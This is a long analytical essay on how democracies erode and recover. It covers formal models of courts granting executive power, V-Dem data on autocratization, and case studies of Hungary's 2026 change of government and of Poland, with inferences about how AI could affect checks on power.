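Grillo and Prato's best-documented example is from Britain, where in August 2019 Boris Johnson's government suspended Parliament for five weeks as the deadline for leaving the European Union approached. Polls found 30 percent of the public in favour and 46 percent against, and Johnson's net approval fell from minus 7 percent in late July to minus 18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and Johnson promised to respect the ruling. By the end of October his net approval was plus 2, but he had also agreed a withdrawal deal that month, which may account for much of the recovery.

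In Turkey, Erdoğan's party lost the 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul and got it annulled, then lost the repeat by a larger margin and accepted the result. Erdoğan's net approval fell from −2.2 percent in March to −6.6 in April, then rose to +1.3 by September. These changes are small, and many other things can affect a president's approval over six months. Still, both episodes follow the sequence the model predicts, and a model in which voters punish every challenge would not explain why the leaders' popularity recovered so soon.

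The mechanism works best when citizens are unsure what the leader wants. If the leader has a clear party programme and a known record, citizens have less reason to fear the worst and so to feel relieved. Under some conditions, even an incumbent who would prefer to leave the norm alone will challenge it to gain popularity.

### Why a court keeps saying yes

In the model in *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020), a court eventually hands the executive complete authority, even though it foresees what the executive will do and the executive obeys its rulings. A court might be a better check on the executive than voters, since judges follow the details and don't have to organise a crowd.

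The two players are an executive and the court. The executive's authority over some area, such as immigration, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In each period both players see how serious the current circumstances are, and the executive claims some amount of authority. If the court upholds the claim, the executive keeps that authority permanently. If the court rejects it, the executive's authority stays at its previous level forever. The court has a preferred level of executive authority for normal times, but wants the executive to have more during a war, disaster or economic slump. It rejects a claim to complete authority if and only if

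θ < ((1 + a)/2 − κ) / (1 − β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ (theta) is how serious the present circumstances are. It is 0 on average, negative in unusually calm periods and high in an emergency.
- *a* is the authority that the executive already has.
- κ (kappa) is the level of authority that the court prefers in normal times.
- β (beta), between 0 and 1, is how much weight the court gives to the next period compared with the present one.

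With the invented values *a* = 0.4, κ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the court refuses a claim to complete authority unless the emergency is at least that serious. If the executive already has authority of 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.2, because an executive with that much power can already deal with most emergencies. So the court does restrain the executive on any particular day.

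But the executive can ask for less. The court's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the executive's authority and the level the court would like. In an average period, with authority at 0.4 and the court preferring 0.3, its dissatisfaction is 0.01. A claim to complete authority, which is 1, would add 0.48, while a claim to 0.41 would add only 0.0021. Rejecting the smaller claim would freeze the executive's powers at 0.4 forever, even in a future war when the court would want the executive to have far more. The executive can always make a claim small enough that the court loses less by allowing it than by giving up this flexibility. So the court upholds the claim, the executive makes another, and authority creeps towards 1.

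Part of the problem is that the court can reject a claim only by ending all future growth in the executive's power, which is too drastic a response to a small claim. Howell and colleagues therefore also consider a milder ruling, which bars only claims larger than the one just rejected. With this ruling, the court still approves some growth in every period. They can no longer prove that the executive always ends up with everything, but it does if it is either very patient or very impatient.

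The possibility of losing an election gives an incumbent a reason not to build up powers that an opponent would inherit. But the executive ends up with complete authority even when incumbents have only an even chance of staying in power. Only a strong disadvantage for incumbents might change this outcome.

The result depends heavily on some of the model's assumptions. One is that the court can never take back authority it has granted. Howell and colleagues argue that American courts hardly ever do so in disputes over executive power, but they acknowledge that a court able to reverse itself even after granting everything would rule out absolutism. The model leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion. It also requires that very serious emergencies be possible, even if extremely rare, because otherwise the court might at some point stop giving way. In the published article, Howell and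 colleagues (2023) describe the result more cautiously, as an "often persistent accumulation of executive authority".

One remedy is to grant emergency powers that expire, so the court doesn't have to choose between a permanent grant and a permanent refusal. The Roman Republic did this for centuries by appointing dictators for terms of about six months. It worked until Sulla abused the office and Julius Caesar made the Senate appoint him for life.

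The model gives mixed support to the idea that slow AI progress is safe. A longer takeoff gives the executive more occasions to make small claims to power, and the court's rulings delay the outcome without preventing it. But Howell and colleagues find that courts tolerate larger claims when circumstances are more volatile. Slow progress seems likely to mean fewer and milder AI-related emergencies, though none of these models tests this, and judges would then have less reason to give way.

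### What AI could change in these models

None of these models includes AI, but they show which quantities matter, and AI could plausibly change several of them. The effects below are inferences, except where a source models AI directly.

*Citizens' information and opinions.* In *Polarization by Design* (2025), which does model AI, an elite needs public support for its policies and has to pay to shift opinion. The elite benefits from a highly polarised public because opinion will be cheaper to shift next time. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, a society with a single elite moves towards polarisation faster. That would probably make Weingast's coordination problem worse, since divided citizens are less likely to agree on what counts as a violation. In Grillo and Prato's model, however, polarisation makes leaders' challenges to democracy rarer but more severe, because citizens' support depends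 less on what the leader does.

AI could also help leaders estimate how far they can go without being stopped. The governments in Chiopris and colleagues' model know the largest reform that citizens will accept, and the executive in Howell and colleagues' model knows what the court will uphold. Real leaders have to guess, and sometimes they overreach and unite their opponents. Software that could predict a court's rulings, or estimate public anger from millions of messages, would help them stay just below these limits.

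The same technology could help citizens see what is happening. An AI system could read every decree, budget and appointment, compare them with the rules of ten years ago and keep a cumulative count of the changes, which no newspaper has the staff to do. It could also make opposition through the courts cheaper. In the lawsuit example, a small case prevented 2.5 worth of damage on average and cost 10 to bring. If AI cut the cost to 2, it would be worth suing over each of the twenty small steps. Better information about a leader's real aims would also make challenge and retreat less rewarding. However, citizens would still have to trust the count, and complaints that are easy to file could produce the false alarms that weaken democracy in Miller's model.

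*The cost of repression.* *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime that can repress activists and choose whether to reveal it. Once the cost of repression falls below a threshold, the regime represses all organised activists and hides it. The argument does not depend on AI, but software that cheaply identifies organisers would lower the cost. The cost could fall for years before crossing the threshold, so the effect might come suddenly. Concealment would also defeat any rule for when to raise the alarm, cumulative or not, because citizens cannot count steps they never hear about. But AI could also make repression harder to hide, by helping reporters and relatives find patterns in arrest records or disappearances.

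*The need for loyal staff.* Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators need good information to survive but tend to end up "surrounded by loyal yet incompetent subordinates". Leaders who put loyalty first get bad advice and poor administration. AI could supply some of the missing competence without an able official's ambitions or scruples, so a leader could do without more of the people who might refuse an order. But dictators also censor the news and spread propaganda, and an AI system that learned from such material could be as badly informed as the officials it replaced. Any records the system keeps of its instructions could also later serve as evidence, if a court or auditor can get them.

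Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Helmke and colleagues in which two parties take turns in government and each refrains from tilting elections as long as the other does. This truce holds only if neither party could gain much by breaking it, and if both could gain about the same. If the governing party got AI tools for drawing districts or targeting voters first, it could have more to gain than its rival. A slow takeoff would give the other party time to catch up, but the truce might still fail because each party could now gain so much from tilting an election that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred it.

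## Cross-country data on democratic decline and recovery

Most of the evidence on how often democracies fail and how often they recover comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks thousands of scholars and other experts to rate countries on matters such as how heavily the government censors the media and whether the executive respects the constitution. Its data cover 202 countries and territories and go back to 1789, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

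### How V-Dem measures decline

V-Dem combines the experts' ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and the freedom to speak, publish and form parties. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. V-Dem's researchers also classify countries as democracies, electoral autocracies or closed autocracies. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards, while closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. A democracy breaks down when it becomes either kind of autocracy.

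*Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) sets out rules for identifying episodes of autocratization. An episode begins when a country's electoral democracy score falls by at least 0.01 in one year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another fall. If a country's score fell by 0.02 a year, the total fall after four years would be 0.08, too little to count. After the fifth year it would reach 0.10, and researchers would record an episode that began in the first year.

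This works like the cumulative alarm in the example of the twenty small steps, because it compares each year with a fixed starting point. But it can detect a decline very late. Cambodia's score fell slightly over many years, and V-Dem first identified an episode there in the 2026 report, which dates the episode's start to 2015.

### How many declining democracies survive

Democracies seldom enter an episode of democratic decline, but most that do become autocracies. Boese and colleagues found 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019. Sixty-five ended in autocracy, 19 stopped short of it and 12 were still undecided, so democracy survived fewer than a quarter of the episodes with a known outcome. Fifty-nine of the 96 episodes began after 1992.

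The exact numbers change because V-Dem recalculates its old scores every year. In a January 2025 policy brief for the V-Dem Institute, Nord and Lindberg counted 99 episodes in democracies up to 2023. Democracy survived throughout only nine of them, so survival is uncommon on either count.

Boese and colleagues then looked for what protects a democracy, first from entering a decline and then from breaking down during one. Strong legislatures, strong courts and national wealth are all associated with a lower risk of decline. Once a decline is under way, wealth and legislatures no longer clearly predict survival, but strong courts, long experience of democracy and democratic neighbours still do. They therefore suggest that courts may be democracy's last line of defence. That would be worrying if real courts gave way to small claims to power as readily as the one in Howell and colleagues' model.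 But the analysis of survival covers only 330 country-years, and courts may simply have stayed strong where leaders never tried very hard to weaken them.

Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, assigns legislatures a larger role. He compares 22 countries where democracy eroded with 13 that avoided erosion even though leaders with doubtful democratic commitments took office. The governing party won an absolute majority of seats in 20 of the 22, but in only three of the 13. His finding is compatible with Boese and colleagues' if a legislature protects democracy mainly when the leader's party doesn't control it. Once the party has control, the legislature tends to pass laws that weaken the other checks on the leader's power.

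### How many countries recover

Some democracies recover after they break down. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examines U-turns, in which a country autocratizes and then, soon afterwards and as part of the same process, moves back towards democracy. An earlier version of the paper (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) gives Zambia as an example. Its government restricted speech and assembly, and the opposition that mobilised in response won the 2021 election. Ghana began to democratize in 1992 but does not qualify, because the regime that followed the 1981 coup against its democracy had ruled for too long for the recovery to count as a reaction to the coup.

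Nord and colleagues (2025) identified 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 102 (52 percent) became U-turns, meaning that democratization closely followed the decline. In the last 30 years of that period, the share was 73 percent. U-turns lasted eight years on average. Seventy of the 102 restored roughly the earlier level of democracy and 22 exceeded it, so about 90 percent left the country at least as democratic as before.

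Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examine how long such recoveries last. They use the data from the 2024 version, keeping only countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. They count a recovery as enduring if the country's electoral democracy score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 82 percent of recoveries passed this test. Since then, only about 10 percent have passed. These were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

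The two findings are compatible because Nord and colleagues measure whether a country returns to its old level of democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether it stays there. If a country's democracy score fell from 0.70 to 0.45, climbed back to 0.70, and then slipped to 0.62 within three years, the first study would count it as a success and the second as a failure.

| | Nord and colleagues (2025) | Bianchi and colleagues |
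|---|---|---|
| Period | 1900 to 2023 | Recoveries since 1994, in data ending in 2022 |
| Countries | Democracies and autocracies | Those that went from democracy to autocracy and back |
| Test of success | Regains or exceeds the earlier level | Loses no more than 0.05 in the next five years |
| Result | About 90 percent of U-turns succeed | Nearly 90 percent of recoveries fail |

Nord and colleagues' result looks more hopeful for democracies than it is because it includes recoveries in countries that were not democracies. In the 2024 data, 68 U-turns returned a country to about its earlier level of democracy, and 36 of those were in countries that were not democracies at the start or at the end. Bianchi and colleagues reasonably object that we learn little about democratic resilience from a dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to normal.

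Bianchi and colleagues' choices shift the result in the opposite direction. They seem to leave out countries that ended up more democratic than before. Their test is also strict. A country can fail it with a fall of just over 0.05, about half of what counts as an episode of autocratization, and can fail it while remaining a democracy. The contrast with earlier decades also comes partly from comparing different kinds of cases. The older recoveries include the Netherlands after the German occupation, and removing a foreign army is a different task from undoing an elected leader's changes.

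The accepted manuscript of Bianchi and colleagues' article also gives slightly inconsistent counts. It lists 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but its percentages fit nine of 11 and two of 19, which would total the 30 cases it mentions elsewhere. Five of the later recoveries ended in 2022, too recently to judge. Without those five, two of either 14 or 16 countries held their level, so more than 85 percent failed to do so in either case.

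### Why recoveries fail

The explanation from Bianchi and colleagues that matters most for checks on power is that new governments are tempted to keep the powers their predecessors built up. An alliance against an autocratic leader usually includes some people who want to restore democracy and others who mainly want to win. After the election, the new leaders inherit a stronger executive than they would have designed, and giving up that strength makes it harder to stay in office.

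Hakainde Hichilema was jailed on trumped-up treason charges under the Zambian president he went on to defeat in 2021. His government decriminalized criticism of the president, but the economy stayed weak and people grew frustrated. The government then prevented opposition parties from organizing and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned Americans in the country about it. At the end of 2025, V-Dem still counted Zambia among the countries moving towards democracy, but classed it as an electoral autocracy, close to the threshold for democracy.

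In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 after promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president he had defeated. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

Even when a new government wants to give up its powers, judges, prosecutors and broadcasting officials loyal to the government that appointed them can block reforms for years, as they have in Poland. Removing them lawfully is slow, but breaking the law to do it faster weakens the rules that the new government says it wants to restore. Help from abroad has also become scarcer. Bianchi and colleagues note that Western governments have cut their funding for democracy and say less about electoral manipulation, because they fear pushing countries towards China or Russia.

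These explanations come from accounts of particular countries, so they do not show how much each cause contributes. The most troubling cause is a new leader's temptation to keep inherited powers, because it persists after voters remove the leader who accumulated them.

### Whether democracy has proved resilient

Some political scientists think pessimists exaggerate democratic decline. Kaufman reports that Levitsky and Way argued in 2023 that democracy had shown "surprising resilience". The number of countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free fell only from 90 to 84 between 2013 and 2023. V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022. Treisman accepted in 2023 that liberal democracies had become less common but found that the overall proportion of democracies was close to its all-time high.

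Kaufman thinks this view is correct but incomplete, because it mostly counts democracies that collapse and overlooks those that suffer serious damage without collapsing. Of the 24 countries he lists where democracy eroded, 12 became electoral autocracies. The other 12, including the United States, Brazil and South Korea, remained democracies, so a study of collapses would miss them. He writes that by 2024 only four of 13 countries that had removed the leaders responsible for the erosion had regained their earlier liberal democracy score, although his table lists only 12 countries.

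The latest V-Dem figures support parts of both views. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. That is eight fewer democracies than at the peak in 2016, but 51 more than 50 years ago. The quality of democracy has fallen further than the number of democracies. The number of liberal democracies, which have the strongest checks on the executive, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31. Autocracies are now home to 74 percent of the world's people.

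Forty-four countries are autocratizing and 18 are democratizing, ten of which are recovering from an earlier decline. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from 50 in 2021, but this doesn't necessarily mean that democracy is recovering, because an episode can also end when an autocracy becomes stable, as in Turkey. Informational checks are a common target. Governments in 32 of the 44 countries have increased media censorship, and Nord and colleagues describe freedom of expression as often the first thing to decline.

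### Whether longer erosion is harder to reverse

Countries seem to recover less easily from a long democratic decline than from a short one, which weakens the claim that slow AI progress is safe. In their policy brief, Nord and Lindberg find that in successful recoveries, the decline stopped about four years after it began and reversed after about six, roughly the length of one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier level after an episode of more than ten years. Nord and Lindberg conclude that recovery after that point is "close to impossible".

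Nord and Lindberg's finding is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't prove that delay itself makes recovery harder. Delay could have that effect, because in ten years a government can replace most senior judges, and young officials may never have worked under any other government. But the same pattern could arise even if delay had no effect. A decline lasts longer when nobody manages to stop it, so countries with weak oppositions would have both longer declines and fewer recoveries. Long declines may also be deeper, and so harder to reverse.

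*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) covers only gradual erosion, which it defines as declines that lasted at least five years and were less steep than a typical coup. Of the 25 countries that have had such an episode since 1990, only four have regained their original liberal democracy score, and only Sri Lanka has held it for five years. Of the other 21, nine are still declining, six began to recover and then slid back, and six began recovering too recently to have finished.

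That is a much lower success rate than Nord and colleagues' 73 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A U-turn may begin in an autocracy, and some U-turns follow coups, while Somer and McCoy include countries whose declines have not ended. Somer and McCoy's judgments about particular countries are also open to dispute. They count Sri Lanka and Poland among their four successes, but Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of a recovery that went wrong, and Kaufman puts Poland at 0.62 in 2024, well below the 0.82 it had before its decline.

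Leaders also choose their pace partly according to the resistance they expect. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2019 that blatant moves provoke too much opposition. If so, erosion is slow in some countries because the leader's opponents are strong enough to deter anything faster. Those countries should recover more often than most, so the low recovery rate that Somer and McCoy found is more worrying.

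However, elected governments don't always erode checks on their power slowly. Nord and colleagues find that the US score for the legislature's ability to restrain the executive fell by a third in 2025 alone, while elections remained largely unaffected. Countries in the current wave have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in that year. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop in their liberal democracy score, five after military coups and one after a president seized extra powers. An executive can therefore remove checks quickly without cancelling an election, and this can happen whether AI progress is slow or fast.

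### What the data cannot show about AI

Almost none of these episodes involved capable AI. Most of the leaders removed by voters, courts or protesters had needed many officials and police to carry out their orders. Nord and Lindberg find that recent U-turns usually depended on some mixture of independent courts, fair elections, united opposition parties and mass protest. AI could help governments weaken any of these or help citizens strengthen them, and past recovery rates do not show which effect would be larger. New leaders might also find an effective surveillance system harder to give up than a repressive law, but no dataset yet contains enough cases to test this.

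V-Dem's main indices would probably also register some of the damage late. They cover formal and informational checks well but barely measure how many people a government depends on. If a tax office replaced half its clerks with software, elections would stay as free and judges as independent, so the country's score would not change, even though fewer people inside the government could refuse an order.

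According to Kaufman, Levitsky and Way argue that economic development makes democracies more resilient by spreading money, education and organisation among many people outside the state, which makes it harder for leaders to monopolise power. These checks are largely material, so if AI concentrated wealth and reduced the need for skilled workers, a country could stay as rich as before while losing much of what had made its democracy resilient.

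## Case studies of recovery in Hungary and Poland, and what AI could block

In April 2026, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government after sixteen years. Hardly any democracy that broke down has recovered after declining for more than ten years, and it is too early to say whether Hungary will, since new governments often keep the powers they inherit. But journalists and lawyers have documented the case closely enough to show which conditions made Orbán's defeat possible, and so which ones AI could have removed.

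### How Fidesz removed checks on its power

In 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, which was enough to change the constitution without anyone else's consent. Its new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in January 2012. Over the next decade, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), party loyalists took over the presidency, the Constitutional Court and the offices that prosecute crimes, regulate the media and audit public spending. Many had terms of nine or twelve years. CSIS's *Hungary After Orbán* describes how public money also went to people close to Orbán, often through tenders with a single bidder.

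Most of these measures had a respectable counterpart in some established democracy, which helps explain why few of them caused much alarm alone.

| Area | What Fidesz did | Why it could look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Wrote a new one without the opposition, and required two thirds of parliament to change laws on taxes, state property and much else | The old one dated from the communist period, and many countries protect some laws in this way |
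| Courts | Lowered judges' retirement age to 62, chose constitutional judges alone, and limited the Constitutional Court's review of budget and tax laws | Many countries make judges retire at a fixed age and let politicians choose constitutional judges |
| Elections | Gave the largest party far more seats than its share of the vote | Britain's electoral system often does the same |
| Media | Turned public broadcasting into propaganda and gave state advertising to friendly outlets | Critical websites stayed open, and most governments buy advertising |
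| Patronage | Steered contracts to allies and put 21 public universities under foundations | Contracts went through formal tenders, and foundations run universities elsewhere too |

The measures did more harm together than separately. Gizińska describes how the budget rules worked in *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, an August 2026 commentary for the Polish research institute OSW. An opposition party that won a narrow majority could not have changed the tax rules, because that required two thirds of parliament. A Budget Council staffed by Fidesz appointees could have vetoed its budget, and without a budget, parliament could have been dissolved. Each rule on its own would have looked like routine financial administration. In *Rebuilding a Constitutional Democracy*, a published conversation with Hinsey, the constitutional scholar Tóth calls Orbán's measures "interconnected elements of an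 autocratic system".

Winning in court didn't always help. In 2011, Hungary forced out hundreds of senior judges by lowering their retirement age. The EU's highest court ruled the change unlawful in 2012 and Hungary reversed it a year later, but Fidesz had already reshaped the courts. Human Rights Watch notes in *Hungary* (2026) that the government also lifted a retirement age in 2013, when doing so let five of its preferred constitutional judges stay.

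### Alarm and caution among defenders of democracy

Somer and McCoy use the term "regime uncertainty" for the doubt that such piecemeal changes create. People can't tell whether they are facing policies they dislike or an attack on democracy, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. Those who want to defend democracy split into three groups. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and want to keep to ordinary opposition in parliament and the courts. Alarmists see an imminent danger and favour extraordinary measures, such as general strikes or election boycotts. Strategic alarmists also see the danger, but mostly use ordinary methods because they doubt that the public would support more drastic ones.

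Caution can help a government take the decisive step. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, voters had to accept or reject all the constitutional amendments together. A few made it possible to pack the courts, but most were uncontroversial, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. Many democrats judged the amendments one by one, decided the good outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes".

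Warning that democracy is ending can backfire. Opposition politicians who give the warning also want the leader's job, so voters may take it for ordinary ambition. Voters who do believe it may conclude that there is no point in voting. In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez tried a coup, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, all of which failed. They then denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent, struggled to get their supporters to vote in local elections later that year, and boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. Chávez's party gained complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court.

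Turkish opposition leaders later took the strategic course. They told voters that elections were winnable while admitting in private how unfair the contest had become. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed the decline, but it didn't stop it.

Defenders of democracy find it easier to agree as the danger becomes plainer. In March 2025, the Democratic leader in the US Senate helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which angered much of his party. By January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats were united in threatening a shutdown. But waiting for agreement can mean acting too late. Venezuela's opposition parties united fully only in 2015, about fifteen years into the country's democratic decline. They won the legislature, but by then the government could simply strip it of its powers.

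The campaign that defeated Orbán came closest to strategic alarm by this classification. Its leader, Péter Magyar, talked mostly about health care, schools and living standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hungary's Creep Toward Autocracy Helped Inspire Trump*. He asked people to vote rather than boycott or strike.

### How the electoral law helped the opposition

Magyar's centre-right party, Tisza, was barely two years old when it won 53 percent of the party-list vote on 12 April 2026, against 39 percent for Fidesz. Turnout was about 79 percent, the highest since the fall of communism. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, or 71 percent, and Orbán conceded that night. Four days earlier, Somer and McCoy had still listed Hungary among the nine countries where democracy was eroding.

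Fidesz had designed the electoral law that gave Tisza so many seats. Each of 106 districts elects one member, and national party lists fill the other 93 seats. If a candidate wins a district by 10,000 votes, almost all of that margin is also added to the party's list total, so the party that wins most districts gains extra list seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the 2022 result was nearly the same with the parties reversed. Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, while a united opposition won 28 percent of the seats with 37 percent of the vote.

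A rule that exaggerates the winner's majority protects a government only while it is the largest party. Once Fidesz fell behind, the same rule gave its opponents the power to rewrite the constitution. Tisza won 141 seats, only eight more than it needed to do that.

### What the new government has dismantled

Hungary's parliament passed two constitutional amendments in the summer of 2026. The first, in June, limits anyone to eight years as prime minister and counts past terms, so Orbán can't return. The second, the 17th Amendment, passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 with Fidesz absent (Xinhua, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026). It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. A new age limit of 70 removed four of the fifteen constitutional judges, including the court's president. The amendment also let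 the court review budget and tax laws again and abolished the Budget Council's veto.

Parliament had already voted to close the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz created in 2023 to investigate journalists and civil groups. The government replaced the managers of public broadcasting and suspended its news programmes. For several days the screens instead showed an apology that began "Public media should not lie" (Szijarto, *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*, 2026). By October, the government said it had amended more than a hundred pieces of legislation, and the EU released 4.2 billion euros that it had frozen in 2022, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

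Fidesz appointees proved harder to remove than laws. In his victory speech, Magyar called on the main appointees to resign, and they refused (The Bulwark, *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*). The prosecutor general gave in after repeated demands, but eleven constitutional judges kept their seats. The 17th Amendment also left the head of the Kúria, Hungary's highest ordinary court, in office. It let judges start a process to remove him, which would probably require a two-thirds vote. Three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, think this could make matters worse (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). If 60 percent of the judges voted against him, he would stay in office after most of his colleagues had rejected him.

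The money will be hard to recover as well. A new agency can investigate and reclaim stolen public assets, but Carothers (2026) warns in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal. Fidesz also retains its local networks and friendly media.

### Whether Tisza will give up the powers it inherited

Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional law scholar, told ECPS, a research centre on populism, that Magyar could "step into the driver's seat" of the system Orbán built and become the next dictator. She said the important question is whether he can change the system so that voters could replace him too.

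Critics object most to a twelve-year limit on serving in parliament, which counts past terms and applies from the next general election. It will bar many Fidesz politicians from standing but hardly affect Tisza's, because the party is so new. Gizińska calls the limit unprecedented in Europe. Fazekas and colleagues see no urgent need for it and fear that it serves Tisza rather than the rule of law. They also criticise the government for giving the public only five days to comment on the 17th Amendment.

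People who agree about almost everything else disagree about the removal of President Sulyok. Human Rights Watch objected that the constitution already provided for impeachment. But the Constitutional Court, led by a long-time ally of Orbán, would have conducted the case. Fazekas and colleagues accept that Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him, though the government gave almost no reasons. They would have gone further with the Constitutional Court and ended the terms of every judge Fidesz had chosen without real opposition involvement, because they consider that test more objective than age. Other critics worry that a future two-thirds majority could use the same method to remove Tisza's appointees.

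One way to judge the government is by whom each change restrains. The eight-year limit applies to Magyar as well as Orbán. The Constitutional Court's power to strike down tax laws will apply to Tisza's laws too. Because fewer laws now need a two-thirds majority, Tisza's successors will find it easier to undo its work. The government also wants to make constitutional majorities harder to win, as Teraz.sk reported in *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). A leader who planned to keep Orbán's powers would have little reason to do any of this. However, the twelve-year rule mainly restrains the opposition, and the asset agency could become a political weapon if it investigates only one side.

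Public opinion seems to restrain the government too. Magyar promised to consult widely on a new president, but named the chess grandmaster Judit Polgár as his favourite before the consultation had begun. Tisza's poll ratings fell for the first time, and the party instead nominated András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whose term Fidesz had cut short in 2011. Parliament elected him in August.

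The bigger tests will be the new constitution the government has promised and the next general election, due in 2030. Drafting the constitution is expected to take a year or more and end in a referendum.

### Poland without a supermajority

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, after eight years of government by the Law and Justice party. The coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, but it needed 276 votes to override a presidential veto and more to change the constitution. The president was an ally of the old government, as his successor is. Social Europe blames this lack of power for Poland's failure to undo the damage.

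| | Hungary from 2026 | Poland from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Tisza can amend or replace it alone | The coalition can't amend it alone |
| President | Removed by amendment | Can veto reforms |
| Courts | Four constitutional judges removed, wider powers restored | Contested judges and a presidential veto hold up reform |
| Public media | New managers and a new media law | New managers without a new law |
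| Main criticism | Uses its supermajority as Fidesz did | Stretches the law to get around obstacles |

Critics have accused both governments of copying their predecessors. In Poland, Prospect notes, the accusation followed the coalition's quick action on the courts and public media. A new government with too little power is tempted to stretch the law, but having enough power to act lawfully also makes abuse easier. Poland's president has delayed the repair of the courts, but he also restrains Tusk, and nobody in Hungary's parliament can restrain Magyar in the same way.

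### AI and covert operations in the campaign

Political Capital's *Synthetic Influence* found that Fidesz and its allies used AI more intensively than anyone else in the Hungarian campaign. In September 2025, a pro-government outlet published a 600-page document that it presented as Tisza's programme. Tisza immediately denied that the document was its own, and the Carnegie Endowment reports credible signs that AI had written it. The government nevertheless mailed every household a questionnaire about the "Tisza tax". Public television news also showed an unlabelled AI-generated clip of an invented reporter interviewing an invented person about the tax, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025).

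A group that backed Fidesz spent more than 1.5 million euros promoting its posts on Facebook and YouTube, according to The Sun (Malaysia), and its videos included deepfakes of Magyar. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos. One Fidesz video showed a fictional battlefield execution to warn that a change of government could bring war.

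Fidesz still lost by almost fifteen points. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, nevertheless expects others to copy Fidesz's methods. The large number of AI videos did not keep an unpopular government in power, but they may have reduced its margin of defeat.

The covert side of the campaign is harder to establish. Someone calling himself Henry tried to recruit a young IT specialist who worked with Tisza and told him of a plan to paralyse the party's systems before the election, according to Direkt36's *Planting a spy pen might have been part of the covert operation*. The specialist pretended to cooperate, took screenshots of the messages and showed them to Tisza's head of cyber defence. Telex's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell who Henry was or whom he worked for. Bence Szabó, a police detective who worked on the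 case, considers it obvious that a secret service was behind Henry. In Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up*, he says pressure from the domestic intelligence agency stopped the police from investigating.

The Budapest Times published an opposing account, alleging that the specialists whom Direkt36 defended had contacts with foreign intelligence and were trying to acquire spyware, and that Hungarian counterintelligence had been watching them since before Tisza existed. Neither account shows that either side used spyware against the other in the campaign, or that AI played any part in the operation.

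### Which parts of the recovery AI could block

Hungary's recovery depended on an insider who defected, officials who spoke out, independent online media, volunteers, anger at corruption and a reliable vote count. The campaign provides evidence mainly about AI's use in propaganda, so most of what AI might do to these six factors is inference.

Magyar had spent two decades around Fidesz as a diplomat, a manager in state companies and the husband of Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party in early 2024, after a scandal over a presidential pardon. AI is unlikely to leave governments without such insiders soon, because even a highly automated government would have ministers, and ministers have families and friends. But software that reads officials' messages could spot a disaffected insider early, and convincing fake audio makes it easier for a government to dismiss a genuine recording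 that a defector publishes.

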